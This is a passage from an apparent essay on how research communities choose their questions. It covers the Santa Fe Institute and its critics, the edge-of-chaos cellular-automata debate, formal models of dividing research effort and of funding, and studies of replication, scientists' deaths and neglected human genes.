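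The physicist Arthur Iberall had a better claim to have been overlooked. In *Complexity Study*, a letter to *Physics Today*, Iberall (1994) complained that Anderson's columns were establishing a history of the subject that left out his group. The group had worked on complex systems since the 1940s and had written one paper with Warren McCulloch, the chairman of the Macy conferences. Iberall's method was to work out a system's basic processes from physical knowledge and data, with little formal mathematics. Disciplinary journals usually rejected such work, so the group's more than 200 papers and reports were scattered across many publications. Anderson replied that the institute had not started the field and had no monopoly on it. He named McCulloch among the field's pioneers and acknowledged a personal debt to Iberall, who had introduced him to many of the people working in it at a conference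 in 1980.

This exchange partly supports Umpleby's complaint that Santa Fe authors rarely refer to cybernetics and systems theory, since Anderson named these predecessors only when one of them objected. But his columns had no bibliography, and Umpleby gives no citation counts. *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, a later paper from the Santa Fe circle, is weak evidence against the complaint. It cites a book by John von Neumann, a regular at the Macy conferences, but computer scientists cite that book too. A proper test would count references to Wiener, Ashby and McCulloch across the institute's publications and compare the results with counts from other work on the same problems.

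Umpleby doesn't put all the blame on Santa Fe. He thinks people reinvented the ideas of cybernetics because hardly any university taught them. The institute has since started a project in which leading researchers comment on "foundational" papers. Petter Holme (2024), in *Salon des refusés*, complains of five blatant omissions and says that some of the chosen papers founded quite different lines of research. He recognises that the project was limited to journal articles.

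### Computing at the edge of chaos

Packard and his colleague Christopher Langton proposed one of the institute's favourite ideas, that systems compute best at the "edge of chaos", between rigid order and apparent randomness. They studied it with cellular automata, the simplest of which is a row of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. At every step, a fixed rule gives each cell a new value that depends on its own value and those of its neighbours. Packard used neighbourhoods of seven cells, the cell itself and three on each side. A rule sets an output for each of the 2⁷, or 128, patterns that seven cells can form, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules.

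Langton described each rule by a number, λ (lambda), the share of its outputs that are 1. If λ is 0, every cell becomes 0 and stays 0. As λ rises towards ½, the average automaton goes from fixed patterns to repeating ones, then to long-lived irregular structures, and finally to apparent randomness. Above ½ the same stages occur in reverse. Langton reasoned that computation needs both memory and communication, and that a system is most likely to have both near the boundary between order and chaos. Packard used the speed at which small changes spread to estimate that his rules reached this boundary at λ values of about 0.25 and 0.80.

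In 1988 Packard reported a test in which the automaton had to end with every cell at 1 if more than half had started as 1, and with every cell at 0 otherwise. This is difficult because the answer depends on the whole row, while each cell responds only to its neighbours.

Packard searched for good rules with a genetic algorithm, a method modelled on natural selection. It started with random rules spread evenly across the values of λ and scored each by the share of cells that ended up correct. It removed the worst rules and replaced them with new ones, made by splicing together pairs of the remaining rules and changing a few outputs at random. After 100 rounds, most rules had λ values near 0.24 or 0.83. Packard concluded that when a task requires complex computation, evolution tends to select rules near the edge of chaos.

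Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993), in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, pointed out a problem with this result. The task treats 0 and 1 alike, but a rule with λ well below ½ turns more neighbourhoods into 0 than into 1. It will therefore reduce the number of 1s in some starting rows that have a small majority of 1s, and may give the wrong answer. The best rules should therefore have λ close to ½. A rule that other researchers had designed by hand fits this argument, with a λ of exactly ½ and a score of about 0.98 out of 1.

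They then ran a similar experiment on a ring of 149 cells, with 100 rules in each population. In every round they tested the rules on 300 new starting patterns, half of them with a majority of 1s, then kept the best 50 rules and bred 50 new ones. After 30 runs of 100 rounds each, none of their rules were in the regions where Packard had found most of his. Theirs gathered around 0.43 and 0.57, and the best scored about 0.95. A typical successful rule turned nearly everything to 0 unless there was a large block of 1s, which it enlarged, while others did the same with 0s and 1s swapped.

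Random changes could also have produced these results. About 16 million times as many rules have 64 ones among their 128 outputs as have 32, so random changes push a population towards ½. Mitchell and colleagues checked this by turning selection off, and the rules drifted to ½ within about ten rounds. With selection on, they split into two groups on either side of ½ from about the thirty-fifth round, which drift does not explain. Packard had also penalised rules that were too similar, but Mitchell and colleagues did not reproduce his result when they added a penalty of this kind.

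They never found out why Packard's result had been so different. They did not have all of his settings, and he had not reported how well the rules near the edge performed. Their work shows that his experiment was poor evidence for the idea, but it does not disprove the idea, because the majority task calls for λ near ½ whether or not other kinds of computation are easiest at the edge of chaos. Langton had also claimed that λ predicts behaviour well only for large enough sets of rules, and Packard's set of seven-cell rules may have been too small.

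### Critics on the payroll

The institute paid for part of this work and issued it as a working paper. Melanie Mitchell and Peter Hraber worked there, Crutchfield had been a student with Packard in Santa Cruz, and they thanked Packard and Langton for their help. Packard, whose work they were criticising, also told them unpublished details of his method. So people inside the network could attack an idea popular there and remain part of it.

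But the critics, who doubted that evolution favours a general ability to compute, tested this with cellular automata, as Packard had, rather than with organisms. A biologist who thought cellular automata were a poor model of life would have had little reason to rerun the experiment. The criticism did not settle the matter either. Mitchell later complained that supporters of the edge of chaos kept changing its definition, which made it "a moving target".

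She said this to the journalist John Horgan, who wrote the best-known attack on the institute. In his *Scientific American* article *From Complexity to Perplexity*, Horgan (1995) argued that researchers there were unlikely to find a unified theory of complex systems. They could not agree on what complexity was, and one physicist had listed at least 31 definitions. Horgan also argued that they relied too heavily on computer models, which might resemble nature only by accident.

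Several of his strongest sources were insiders. Jack Cowan, still a board member, complained that when a simulation reminded some colleagues of something in biology or physics, they immediately assumed it was a decent model. The biologist John Maynard Smith had twice spent a week at the institute. He called artificial life, the attempt to study life by simulating it, "basically a fact-free science".

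Arthur blamed journalists for 90% of the exaggeration. But Holland had said in a lecture that general principles govern all complex adaptive systems and point towards solutions to problems such as AIDS and trade balances, so the institute's scientists were responsible for some of it. Other scientists there, including Mitchell and Anderson, did not expect a unified theory. Horgan replied that without one, the institute was just another place where people used computers to work in their own fields. This seems unfair, because an economist can learn a useful method from an immunologist even if no single theory covers both subjects.

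Horgan had cited the philosopher Naomi Oreskes's argument that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system. Anderson replied in his 1996 review of Horgan's book *The End of Science* that by this standard nobody could verify anything about the outside world, and that scientists usually want to understand a system rather than predict it in numerical detail. This is a reasonable reply to Oreskes, but it doesn't address Maynard Smith's complaint that people at Santa Fe hardly mentioned facts. Anderson largely agreed with the critics on that point. In the Times Higher Education review of 1995, he had called the field's greatest problem "maintaining its sometimes tenuous connection with the nonvirtual world".

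Maynard Smith did not dismiss the institute. In a mailing-list post titled *economic irreducible complexity*, Brian Harper (1996) quotes an account from the institute's own bulletin of a friendly debate between Maynard Smith and Kauffman, his former student. Maynard Smith said he could spend a week at Santa Fe without hearing a single fact, and Kauffman replied, "Now that's a fact!" Harper thought Maynard Smith would hardly have kept taking part if he considered the whole field a sham.

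### Wider topics, narrower methods

The institute widened the range of topics that its members could study together. In *Is Complexity Physics?* (1991), Anderson wrote that when university departments had to judge job applicants in fields such as neural networks and self-organisation, it was easier to prefer someone more orthodox. Li Vigni's *Complexity Sciences* (2021) similarly finds that most of the specialties involved are fairly marginal in their own disciplines, and describes complexity science as a "platform" on which they can meet. The range still had gaps. In 1994 Cowan hoped that the institute would do more on human behaviour, although he had started it in order to apply science to human affairs. Few of the topics were new, since Prigogine, Haken and Iberall had all been looking for principles that applied across several sciences.

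The range of methods in complexity science became narrower. Li Vigni (2025) reports in *The Santa Fe Institute's economic and geographical influence* that most complexity institutes around the world have computers but no laboratories, and he traces this partly to Santa Fe. The founders had expected to do some experiments, but they could not raise the money they wanted, and tight budgets led the institute to settle permanently in a residential area on the edge of town. Before it moved in, the neighbours and the local administration objected publicly and prevented it from building experimental facilities that might be noxious. Institutes modelled on Santa Fe went on to use much the same methods.

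If Li Vigni is right, a local planning dispute helped determine how researchers in other countries study complex systems. The dispute cannot be the whole explanation, because by 1995 the institute had a budget of $5 million and could have worked with laboratories elsewhere. Li Vigni notes that nothing prevents complexity researchers from combining their models with more empirical work, but very few do. Many of the founders' physicist friends were already good at modelling, so the way the institute recruited probably reinforced the reliance on it.

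The institute brought together people from more disciplines than a university department would, but it found them through a fairly narrow circle. Young researchers could come as postdocs or attend its summer schools. In 1995 it had only six full-time researchers, while the 50 members of its "external faculty" worked elsewhere. This limited the institute's power over them, because someone who fell out with its leaders would still have a job. The arrangement also made it harder to turn complexity science into a discipline with its own posts and students. Li Vigni thinks the institute failed to do this, despite its cultural influence.

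## When do formal models say that spreading decisions helps?

History alone can't show how much it matters that many people choose a field's questions, because nobody can rerun the 1930s with ten people in Warren Weaver's position instead of one. Philosophers and economists have therefore built simplified models of research communities, in which they can change how people choose their work and see what follows. Most of these models are about how researchers divide their effort among approaches. That is a separate question from how many people make the decisions, since one funder can pay for several approaches and fifty funders can all pay for the same one.

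### Ten researchers and two methods

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) describes chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models from toy parts. Everyone agrees that a chemist has a better chance with crystallography, so they all use it, and they still haven't solved the problem.

The chemists mistakenly ignore diminishing returns. Suppose ten researchers can choose between two methods. If n people use the better one, it succeeds with probability 0.8(1 − 0.5ⁿ). Its chance of success is 0.4 with one person, 0.6 with two and 0.7 with three, but it stays below 0.8 however many people use it. The other method succeeds with probability 0.4(1 − 0.5ⁿ).

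If all ten use the better method, the community succeeds with probability 0.80. If six use it and four use the other, the two methods fail with probabilities of about 0.21 and 0.63. If the methods fail independently, both fail with probability 0.13, so the community succeeds with probability 0.87, and no other split does better. The tenth person on the better method adds less than 0.001 to the community's chance of success, but would add about 0.04 as the first person on the worse one.

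But individuals may still crowd together, even if they are all sensible and well informed. A researcher who wants to be on the method that finds the answer will compare 0.80 with the 0.20 that one person can achieve on the other method, and stay put.

Kitcher argues that ambition can lead researchers to spread out across methods. Suppose each method that works earns a prize, and everyone using that method has an equal chance of receiving it. If all ten researchers use the better method, each has a chance of about 0.08 of receiving a prize. A researcher who switches to the other method has a chance of 0.20, because nobody else is using it. In this example, researchers keep switching until seven use the better method and three use the other, which again gives the community a chance of success of about 0.87.

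Kitcher worked out when a community should split between two methods with returns of this kind, assuming for simplicity that they cannot both succeed. Splitting is best whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ < kN, where p₁ and p₂ are the two methods' ceilings, N is the number of researchers, and k is the speed at which a method responds to extra effort. Large communities should therefore divide their effort, and so should communities whose methods respond quickly or look about equally promising.

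Ambition works less well when a method needs a critical mass. Suppose a hundred researchers can choose between two methods that each need 20 people to reach their ceilings, which are again 0.8 and 0.4. On the S-shaped curve that Kitcher uses for such cases, one person brings a method to less than 1% of its ceiling, and five people bring it to 16%. If everyone is on the better method, each has a 0.008 chance of the prize. Someone who switches to the other method alone has a chance of only 0.003, but if five switch together, each has a chance of about 0.013. Kitcher concludes that "a certain amount of local autocracy" can help, since the head of a laboratory can move a whole group at once.

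Biophysics had a similar problem in 1938, and a patron with enough money could have moved many young physicists into it together. Concentrated authority can therefore spread a community's effort, if the person who holds it wants to.

### Five funders with one opinion

The researchers in Kitcher's model choose for themselves, but in practice they usually need funding, and funders with correlated judgement can act like a single funder. If each of five funders rejects an unusual idea with probability 0.8, the probability that it goes unfunded is 0.33 (0.8⁵) when they judge independently and 0.8 when they always agree. If they follow a common verdict half the time and judge independently the other half, the probability is 0.56.

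Given 100 such ideas, the five funders will make about 100 grants in total, whether they always agree or judge independently. If they always agree, 20 ideas get five grants each, whereas independent funders spread the grants over about 67 ideas. Spreading the grants is better if one is enough to test an idea. But if an idea needs equipment that costs five grants, funders who agree can test 20 ideas and independent funders will hardly ever test any.

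Funders can come to agree without sharing advisers or prejudices. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, illustrates this with a bag of red and blue marbles. People take turns drawing three marbles in private, then announce which colour they think is more common in the bag. You are fourth, you draw two blue and one red, and the three people before you have all said red. The first of them must have drawn at least two reds. Adding those three marbles to yours gives at best a tie for blue, and the second announcement makes red a little more likely. So you say red, and so does everyone after you who reasons the same way. The group can settle on the wrong colour even though its marbles, taken together, pointed to the right one.

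Economists call this an information cascade. In laboratory experiments, groups also fail to use all the information their members have, much as the theory predicts. Some people trust their own marbles and ignore the crowd, and their announcements help later participants by giving them new information.

Funders who watch each other could easily fall into a cascade. A foundation that sees three respected ones decline a proposal has a good reason to decline it too, but the next foundation then learns very little from its refusal. After five refusals, the proposal appears to have failed five independent reviews, when only the first one or two funders assessed it themselves. Funders could partly avoid this by writing down their own judgement before they learn anyone else's.

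### Can a community learn more by talking less?

In a cascade, people see each other's decisions but not the evidence behind them. Sharing all results would not necessarily solve the problem. Zollman (2007) found that a simulated community of scientists can be more reliable when its members know less about each other's experiments.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model with a group of doctors. An old drug works in 50% of cases and a new one in 50.1%, but the doctors know only that the new drug's success rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each doctor starts with a random level of confidence that the new drug is better and prescribes it if that confidence is above one half. In every round, each doctor treats 1,000 patients, looks at their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with, and updates their confidence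 using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

The danger is that all the doctors give up the new drug. Only its success rate is in doubt, so once nobody prescribes it, nobody learns anything more. A doctor who is 55% confident in the drug and sees it work for only 470 of 1,000 patients will drop to 49% and stop prescribing it. Results that bad are unlucky but not very rare. If all the doctors are in contact, the results reach everyone at once and may persuade the whole group to stop. In a ring, where each doctor hears only from two neighbours, doctors elsewhere keep prescribing the drug and may later persuade the others to resume.

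Zollman calls this period of continued disagreement transient diversity. The community keeps several approaches alive long enough to test them, and then converges. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) repeats his example of stomach ulcers. A 1954 study persuaded researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach, so they blamed ulcers on acid and largely stopped looking for bacteria. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren overturned this view in the 1980s. If fewer people had known of the 1954 study, somebody might have kept looking.

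Zollman reported that the ring had an advantage whatever the difference between the two drugs. Rosenstock and her colleagues ran at least 10,000 simulations for each of many settings and found that this advantage mostly disappears. With ten doctors and a new drug that works in 51% of cases, the ring beats the fully connected group by less than two percentage points. At 52.5% there is no measurable difference, because the better drug is easy to recognise. Larger groups also gather enough data to correct a misleading batch of results. With 100 doctors and the original drugs, the fully connected group reaches the right answer 99.12% of the time and the ring 100%, but the ring takes 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

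Less communication therefore helps only when the group is small, each batch of data is small and the options are nearly equal. A young field may well meet the first two conditions. But Rosenstock and colleagues point out that when good data are scarce, it is odd to respond by hiding some of them. A community could instead require more evidence before it drops an idea, or have some members keep testing the less popular option, while still letting everyone see all the results.

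Experiments with volunteers give mixed support. Wu and O'Connor describe one by Derex and Boyd in which teams of six built new technologies out of earlier ones. Teams whose members all saw each other's inventions failed to reach the most advanced technologies, while partly separated teams were much more likely to reach them. But Mason and Watts found that poorly connected groups generally did worse at solving problems. The need for transient diversity itself holds up better. Rosenstock and colleagues found it in all the models they discussed, and it fits Lwoff's success with lysogeny outside the phage group.

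### A central funder that cannot see far

In all these models, the scientists decide what to work on. *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* (Avin, 2017) adds a central funder to an epistemic landscape model. An epistemic landscape is a map of possible research projects, in which similar projects lie close together and height represents how valuable the results would be.

Avin's simulation scatters hills at random over a square grid, where each square is a project and its height is the project's value. It places one scientist on the grid for every 200 squares, each with a grant of two to seven years. When a grant ends, the project's value is added to the community's total, and the scientist applies to work on the most valuable neighbouring square. New applicants appear on random squares. Each run lasts 50 years.

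The landscape also changes as people explore it. Repeating a finished project is worth nothing. A major discovery makes similar projects less valuable, because they are less new, but it also creates a new group of valuable projects elsewhere in the landscape.

Avin compared five ways of choosing among applicants. In the first, the funder knows the value of every project on the map and picks the most valuable, which no real funder could do. In the second, which resembles peer review, the funder also picks the most valuable projects but can judge only those within two squares of past or present work. The third is a lottery, which ignores value. The fourth, "old boys", renews everyone's grant and admits nobody new. The fifth, "triage", gives half the grants to the best projects the funder can judge and the other half by lottery to projects it can't.

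The lottery did much better than peer review on maps of 100 by 100 squares or larger, because it sent some researchers into unexplored areas while peer review kept them near the hills they already knew. When all three kinds of change were at work, the lottery and triage did about as well on large maps as the all-seeing funder. A 100 by 100 map represents 10,000 different proposals on one topic. Avin thinks this is, if anything, too few for a broad subject such as new cancer therapies, but it would be far too many for a narrow speciality.

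The result depends on how far from known work reviewers can judge projects. The lottery beat peer review when reviewers could judge projects two or three squares away. When they could judge projects four or five squares away, peer review did as well as the lottery, but triage still did slightly better. Avin defends the shorter range by citing a study by Boudreau and colleagues, in which reviewers gave the highest scores to proposals with about half of their key terms new. Scores fell steeply when more than 70% were new. If reviewers everywhere share this dislike of novelty, they tend to make the same mistakes, and an applicant gains little by trying another panel.

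This model still has only one funder, which gets a varied set of projects by giving up some control over which ones it funds. A field therefore does not necessarily need many funders to explore widely. Some real agencies have begun to try lotteries, though usually only among proposals that have passed a first check.

### Lottery tickets or a small salary?

A funder can also support unfashionable work by giving everyone a little money. Sakamoto (2023), in *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?*, objects that Avin's model omits this option. In Avin's model, scientists leave as soon as they fail to get a grant, and new ones arrive with completely fresh ideas. In reality, most newcomers trained in an existing laboratory and start with its questions.

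Sakamoto's model has 20 scientists on a map about the same size as Avin's standard one. Part of the budget goes to the five scientists who found the most in the previous round. The rest goes either to five scientists chosen by lot or to all 20 equally. Anyone who does no research for two rounds in a row leaves and is replaced. The replacement either comes from another field and starts at a random place on the map, or comes from a laboratory in the same field and starts where that laboratory is.

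Scientists find clearly more under equal shares than under a lottery when fewer than about 20% of newcomers come from other fields. A scientist far from any hill needs several rounds to reach one. Under the lottery, most of these scientists lose and leave, and students of the survivors replace them, so everyone ends up in the same few places. Equal shares give distant scientists a small, steady income, which keeps them going long enough to cross the low ground. Above 20%, the lottery is slightly ahead, but the choice hardly matters when all newcomers are outsiders.

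In most cases the best policy combined competition with equal shares or a lottery. The exception was a closed field with a lottery, where putting all the money into competition worked best.

These results suggest that the right policy changes as a field ages. A young field that recruits from elsewhere, as molecular biology recruited physicists, gets new ideas from its newcomers and could use either method. Once it trains its own students, it has more reason to give researchers steady funding. But the model assumes that someone with half the money can do half the work, and Sakamoto concedes that very small sums may pay for no research. For example, if Weaver's budget had been divided equally, few laboratories could have bought an ultracentrifuge with their share.

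Peer review already involves a lot of chance. Sakamoto cites an analysis of Australian medical grants by Graves and colleagues, who resampled the reviewers' scores to create 1,000 hypothetical panels. Only 255 of the 620 funded proposals would have been funded by all 1,000 panels. This inconsistency makes panels' decisions less correlated, but it mostly affects borderline proposals and probably does little to help an idea that nearly every reviewer dislikes.

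### When diversity helps the wrong side

In the models so far, everyone wants the right answer. But a company may want an answer that sells its product, and a community with varied methods gives it more to choose from. In a model that Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner published in 2017, a company gives money to scientists whose honest methods happen to favour its product, and the money lets them publish more. The company never bribes anyone or asks for false results. Holman and Bruner had in mind drugs against irregular heartbeat, which companies promoted on the theory that they prevented heart attacks. Thousands of patients died before the dangers became clear.

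The company in that model knows from the start whose methods will suit it, which is unrealistic, so *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) has the company learn this instead. The model has 100 scientists, who reach the correct conclusion 55% of the time on average, though some have better methods than others. The company, which wants the wrong conclusion, tries funding different scientists and gradually favours those who report what it likes. Everyone updates their beliefs on all the results.

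When the company was the only funder, the community moved away from the truth, and this happened more easily when its members' methods varied more. If every method were equally reliable, the company would have nobody to select. When a second funder chose scientists at random, the company could mislead the community only if its methods varied more. A funder who rewards merit may make things worse. In Holman and Bruner's model, such a funder backed the scientists who had published most, and these were the people the company had already picked.

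The scientists in this model differ in the quality of their methods, not in the questions they ask. They also count every result equally, regardless of who paid for it. The random funder can support as many scientists as it likes, which few public agencies could do against a rich industry. Even so, a field can have many independent researchers and still lean towards one patron's conclusions if that patron decides whose work gets done on a large scale.

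### Which kinds of diversity are worth having?

Wu and O'Connor reviewed the ways modellers have sustained transient diversity, and rejected most of them as policies. Limiting communication would be hard to enforce, because scientists want to talk to each other, and it would slow down work on easy problems. Stubbornness and confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits what one already believes, can help a simulated community by keeping doubtful ideas under consideration. But too much of either splits the community into camps that never agree, and nobody knows how to adjust people's stubbornness to the right level.

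Other mechanisms benefit one group but are unjust. In one of Wu's models, a dominant group ignores what a marginalised group reports. The marginalised group then learns more than the dominant one because it hears from everyone. In another, company scientists read everyone's results and keep their own secret. The other scientists explore for longer because they know less, and only the company benefits.

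Even honest exploration can harm patients and researchers. A doctor should not give patients a treatment that the evidence indicates is worse just to keep an idea under study. Researchers who take on unpromising projects for the good of the field risk their careers, and Wu and O'Connor think funders may owe them some compensation.

Wu and O'Connor recommend three things. Funders should coordinate so that somebody pays for less popular approaches. Companies should have to share their results, perhaps after a delay. Institutions should bring in people from groups that science has tended to overlook, and make sure that others take their work seriously. The first recommendation gives central bodies more to do. They admit that coordination is easiest where a few public funders dominate, and much harder where companies pay for most of the research.

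They also allow for short periods when research groups don't communicate. The four teams that made images of a black hole for the Event Horizon Telescope project worked separately, each with its own method, and compared images only at the end. Because the teams had not seen each other's images, their agreement was stronger evidence that the images were accurate.

### When nobody agrees what counts as success

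All these models of research assume that researchers judge success by the same standard. Kitcher's chemists agree on each method's chances and will recognise the right structure when they see it. Zollman's doctors agree on whether a patient has recovered. In Avin's model, the height of the landscape represents the value that a society would place on a result, and everyone shares the same landscape.

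In a preparadigmatic field these assumptions often fail. Suppose half of the ten researchers would accept only a solution from the first method, and the other half only one from the second. Each half would then want all ten people on its own method. A split of six and four would be a political compromise, and 0.87 would no longer measure success as anyone defines it. Kitcher's general definition allows people to have different goals, but he drops this complication before doing any calculations.

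The disagreement also changes the problem the field faces. Kitcher worries that rational people will crowd onto one method because they all rank the methods in the same way. The schools that studied light before Newton ranked them differently, so they had plenty of diversity without anyone arranging it, but none could show that the others were wrong. In the network models, diversity is useful because it is temporary, and it ends because everyone interprets the evidence in the same way. Wu and O'Connor note, however, that scientists often dispute what their results mean and which ones they can fairly compare.

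Zollman's model also starts with a complete list of options. The doctors cannot invent a third drug or discover that the worse drug works very well combined with another. Landscape models leave more room for surprise, but the modeller still fixes the landscape in advance. None of these models describes the situation before 1946, when hardly anyone had thought to ask whether bacteria have sex.

The five-funder calculation needs fewer assumptions because it gives the chance that an idea gets funded without requiring agreement on the idea's worth. Researchers who cannot rank the ideas in their field can therefore still measure how often its funders reject the same ones. Wu and O'Connor suggest lotteries when experts reasonably disagree about which approaches are promising. But most proposed lotteries first screen out weak applications, and people in a field without shared standards will disagree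 about which applications are weak.

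## What do studies of real research communities show?

People who study real research communities can't count how often a community finds the right answer, as a modeller can in a simulation, because they don't know the answer themselves. They use substitutes such as repeat experiments, citations or prizes. Most of the large studies are about biomedicine, where databases record in detail who published what on which subject.

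### Fifty thousand claims about drugs and genes

Zollman's simulated doctors sometimes did better when they saw fewer of each other's results. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, looked for a similar effect in published research. They collected 51,292 published claims that a particular drug or other chemical raises or lowers the activity of a particular human gene. They compared these claims with results from LINCS L1000, a programme in which robots measured the effects of thousands of chemicals on human cells. No research group's expectations had filtered these results. A claim counted as replicated if the robots measured an effect in the same direction.

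Guessing would get about half the directions right, because there are only two. The published claims were right 56% of the time, or 60% counting only effects that were consistent across different cells and doses in the robots' experiments.

To compare communities, Danchev and his co-authors used 2,493 claims that had consistent effects and were supported by several papers. For each claim, they measured how unevenly the papers were spread among their authors. A community is centralised if a few people wrote most of the papers, and decentralised if separate teams wrote one each. The odds of replication in the most centralised community were 0.36 times those in the least centralised. A claim with an 80% chance of replicating in the least centralised community would have a 59% chance in the most centralised one, which is not much better than guessing. A claim with many supporting papers from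 a centralised community was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper.

The study also found that two papers on the same claim agreed 99% of the time if they shared an author and 89% if they did not, a fairly direct measure of correlated judgement. Ten papers from one circle of co-authors are therefore much weaker evidence than ten independent confirmations. Centralised communities also tended to use the same methods and cite the same earlier work, so it is hard to tell whether shared authors or shared methods caused the harm.

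The main weakness is that these findings are correlational. Independent teams may prefer to follow up effects that are large and easy to detect, and such effects would replicate no matter who studied them. Danchev and colleagues adjusted for how much each effect varied between experimental conditions, but this probably removes only part of the problem. They also left out most of the literature, because 89% of the claims rest on a single paper. And they measured whether scientists' answers were right, which is little evidence of whether the questions were worth asking. *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework*, a simulation study, reports that even repeated confirmation does not ensure that a community converges on the truth.

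In an exploratory analysis, if the team that made a claim was also the first to confirm it, the community around that claim ended up much more centralised than if an independent team confirmed it first. Outsiders may have been avoiding topics that one group already seemed to dominate.

### After a leading scientist dies

Outsiders might also avoid a topic because it is nearly exhausted. Separating these explanations requires removing the dominant scientist without changing the topic, and a scientist's early death roughly meets that condition.

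Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still active in research. For each paper a scientist had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, a computer program found the papers most similar to it in keywords, title and abstract. Each of these groups of papers counted as a subfield, and half of the subfields had fewer than 60 papers when the scientist died. The study compared 3,076 of these subfields with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who were still alive. Publication in the two groups had followed the same course before the deaths, so a difference afterwards is good evidence that the deaths caused it.

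After a scientist died, their former co-authors published about 21% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison group, and everyone else published about 9% more. Total output rose by about 5%, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

The additional papers came mostly from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before, not from the dead scientist's established rivals. These newcomers took up the subfield's central questions but brought in newer ideas from elsewhere. All the growth came from papers that cited nothing from the subfield. Outsiders published about 38% more papers that reached the top 1% by citations, but no more rarely cited ones.

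Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the prospect of challenging a famous scientist was enough to discourage outsiders. Few of the 452 scientists held posts that would have let them block competitors' grants or papers. Only three had sat on a grant panel of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, in the five years before they died, and only three had edited a journal. The rise in outsiders' papers was concentrated in the subfields of the most eminent scientists. It was about 18% if the scientist had received more grant money than the median, compared with 1% for the others. Delbrück's influence on the phage group also came mostly from his reputation.

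Some subfields remained closed to outsiders after the death. Outsiders were less likely to enter if a subfield's papers closely resembled each other, if its researchers mostly worked with one another, or if many of the dead scientist's collaborators sat on NIH panels. Entry by outsiders didn't detectably rise where many collaborators sat on panels, compared with a rise of about 14% where few did. This evidence is weaker than the main result because subfields don't become close-knit at random, whereas early deaths are fairly random. Several of the differences are also small enough to be noise.

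It is also unclear whether science as a whole gained. The newcomers published no more in total than before, so their new papers replaced work in other subfields, and nobody measured what those subfields lost. In an earlier working paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that star scientists hold on to their position "a bit too long". In the published version they decline to draw policy conclusions, which is easier to defend.

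### The genes that most laboratories leave alone

Thousands of laboratories choose independently which human genes to study, and they mostly choose the same ones. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, combined 36 sources of data on the genes that carry instructions for making proteins. The 16% of these genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. For 27% of the genes, nobody had published a full study.

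Popular genes tend to be more important, but not in proportion to the attention they get. The most studied genes get about thirteen times as much attention as the least studied, and are three to five times as likely to show signs of importance, such as a statistical link to a disease or evidence that people rarely survive in good health without a working copy.

Stoeger and his colleagues could predict the number of papers on a gene fairly well from just 15 of its physical, chemical and biological features, including its length and how active it is in various tissues. The rank correlation between predicted and actual numbers was 0.61, where 1 would be perfect. These features made a gene easy to study with older methods. Methods have since improved, and scientists already have some initial data on 83% of the genes that haven't been fully studied. Even so, Stoeger and his colleagues estimate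 that at the current rate, studying every gene properly will take at least another fifty years.

Many biologists depend on the NIH for money, so they are not fully independent of each other. But the NIH does not assign them genes to study, and it has grants for exploratory research that do not require preliminary results. Those grants produced the same pattern, with 5% of genes accounting for half of the papers. Letting researchers choose their own questions evidently does little to broaden research if they have all inherited the same tools and literature.

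Later work shows that unfamiliar genes drop out when researchers write up their results. Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, looked at experiments that measure nearly all genes at once. In 148 studies of gene activity, 18,295 genes changed in at least one experiment, but the titles and abstracts named only 161 of them. A low number is expected because an abstract has no room for thousands of names. But the researchers in these studies mostly named genes that were already well studied, although their experiments had pointed just as often to obscure ones.

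Since 2001, papers on obscure genes have typically attracted more citations than papers on well-studied genes, although researchers might expect fewer. Perhaps only the more striking results about obscure genes get published. In Kitcher's model, the larger reward would draw people to the less crowded topic. One obstacle may be that the first person to work on a gene has to make the tools. Richardson and colleagues found that authors were more likely to highlight a gene if a shared repository already stocked a plasmid (a ring of DNA used in experiments) for it. The causation could also run the other way, since laboratories make plasmids for the genes they already study.

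Researchers also favored familiar genes when they studied a new disease. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns*, an analysis from early in the pandemic, found that researchers were ignoring genes that genome-wide data had linked to Covid-19 unless those genes were already popular research subjects.

The imbalance has hardly changed since. Phan, Joshi and colleagues (2025) measured it with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, in *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome*. The coefficient would be 0 if every protein received the same attention in the literature and close to 1 if a single protein received all of it. It was 0.87 in 2013 and 0.85 in 2022. The proteins with the most attention in 2013 also gained the most over the following years, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

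AI tools may reinforce the pattern. *SciHorizon-GENE* (2026) tested language models and found that they answer questions about well-studied genes much more accurately than questions about little-studied ones. A biologist who asks a model for promising genes could therefore get better information about the well-studied ones.

A gene can have few papers for good reasons. Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility*, report that little-studied genes tend to have evolved more recently, to be less active, and to be active in fewer tissues. Such genes are harder to investigate, partly because mice and flies may have no equivalent, so some of the gap reflects sensible judgements about feasibility. In other cases, difficulty is a poor excuse. The gene C1orf106 has the second-strongest genetic link to ulcerative colitis,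 a bowel disease, but nobody followed this up until shortly before 2018, when fairly ordinary laboratory experiments revealed what the gene does.

### One endowment and many choices

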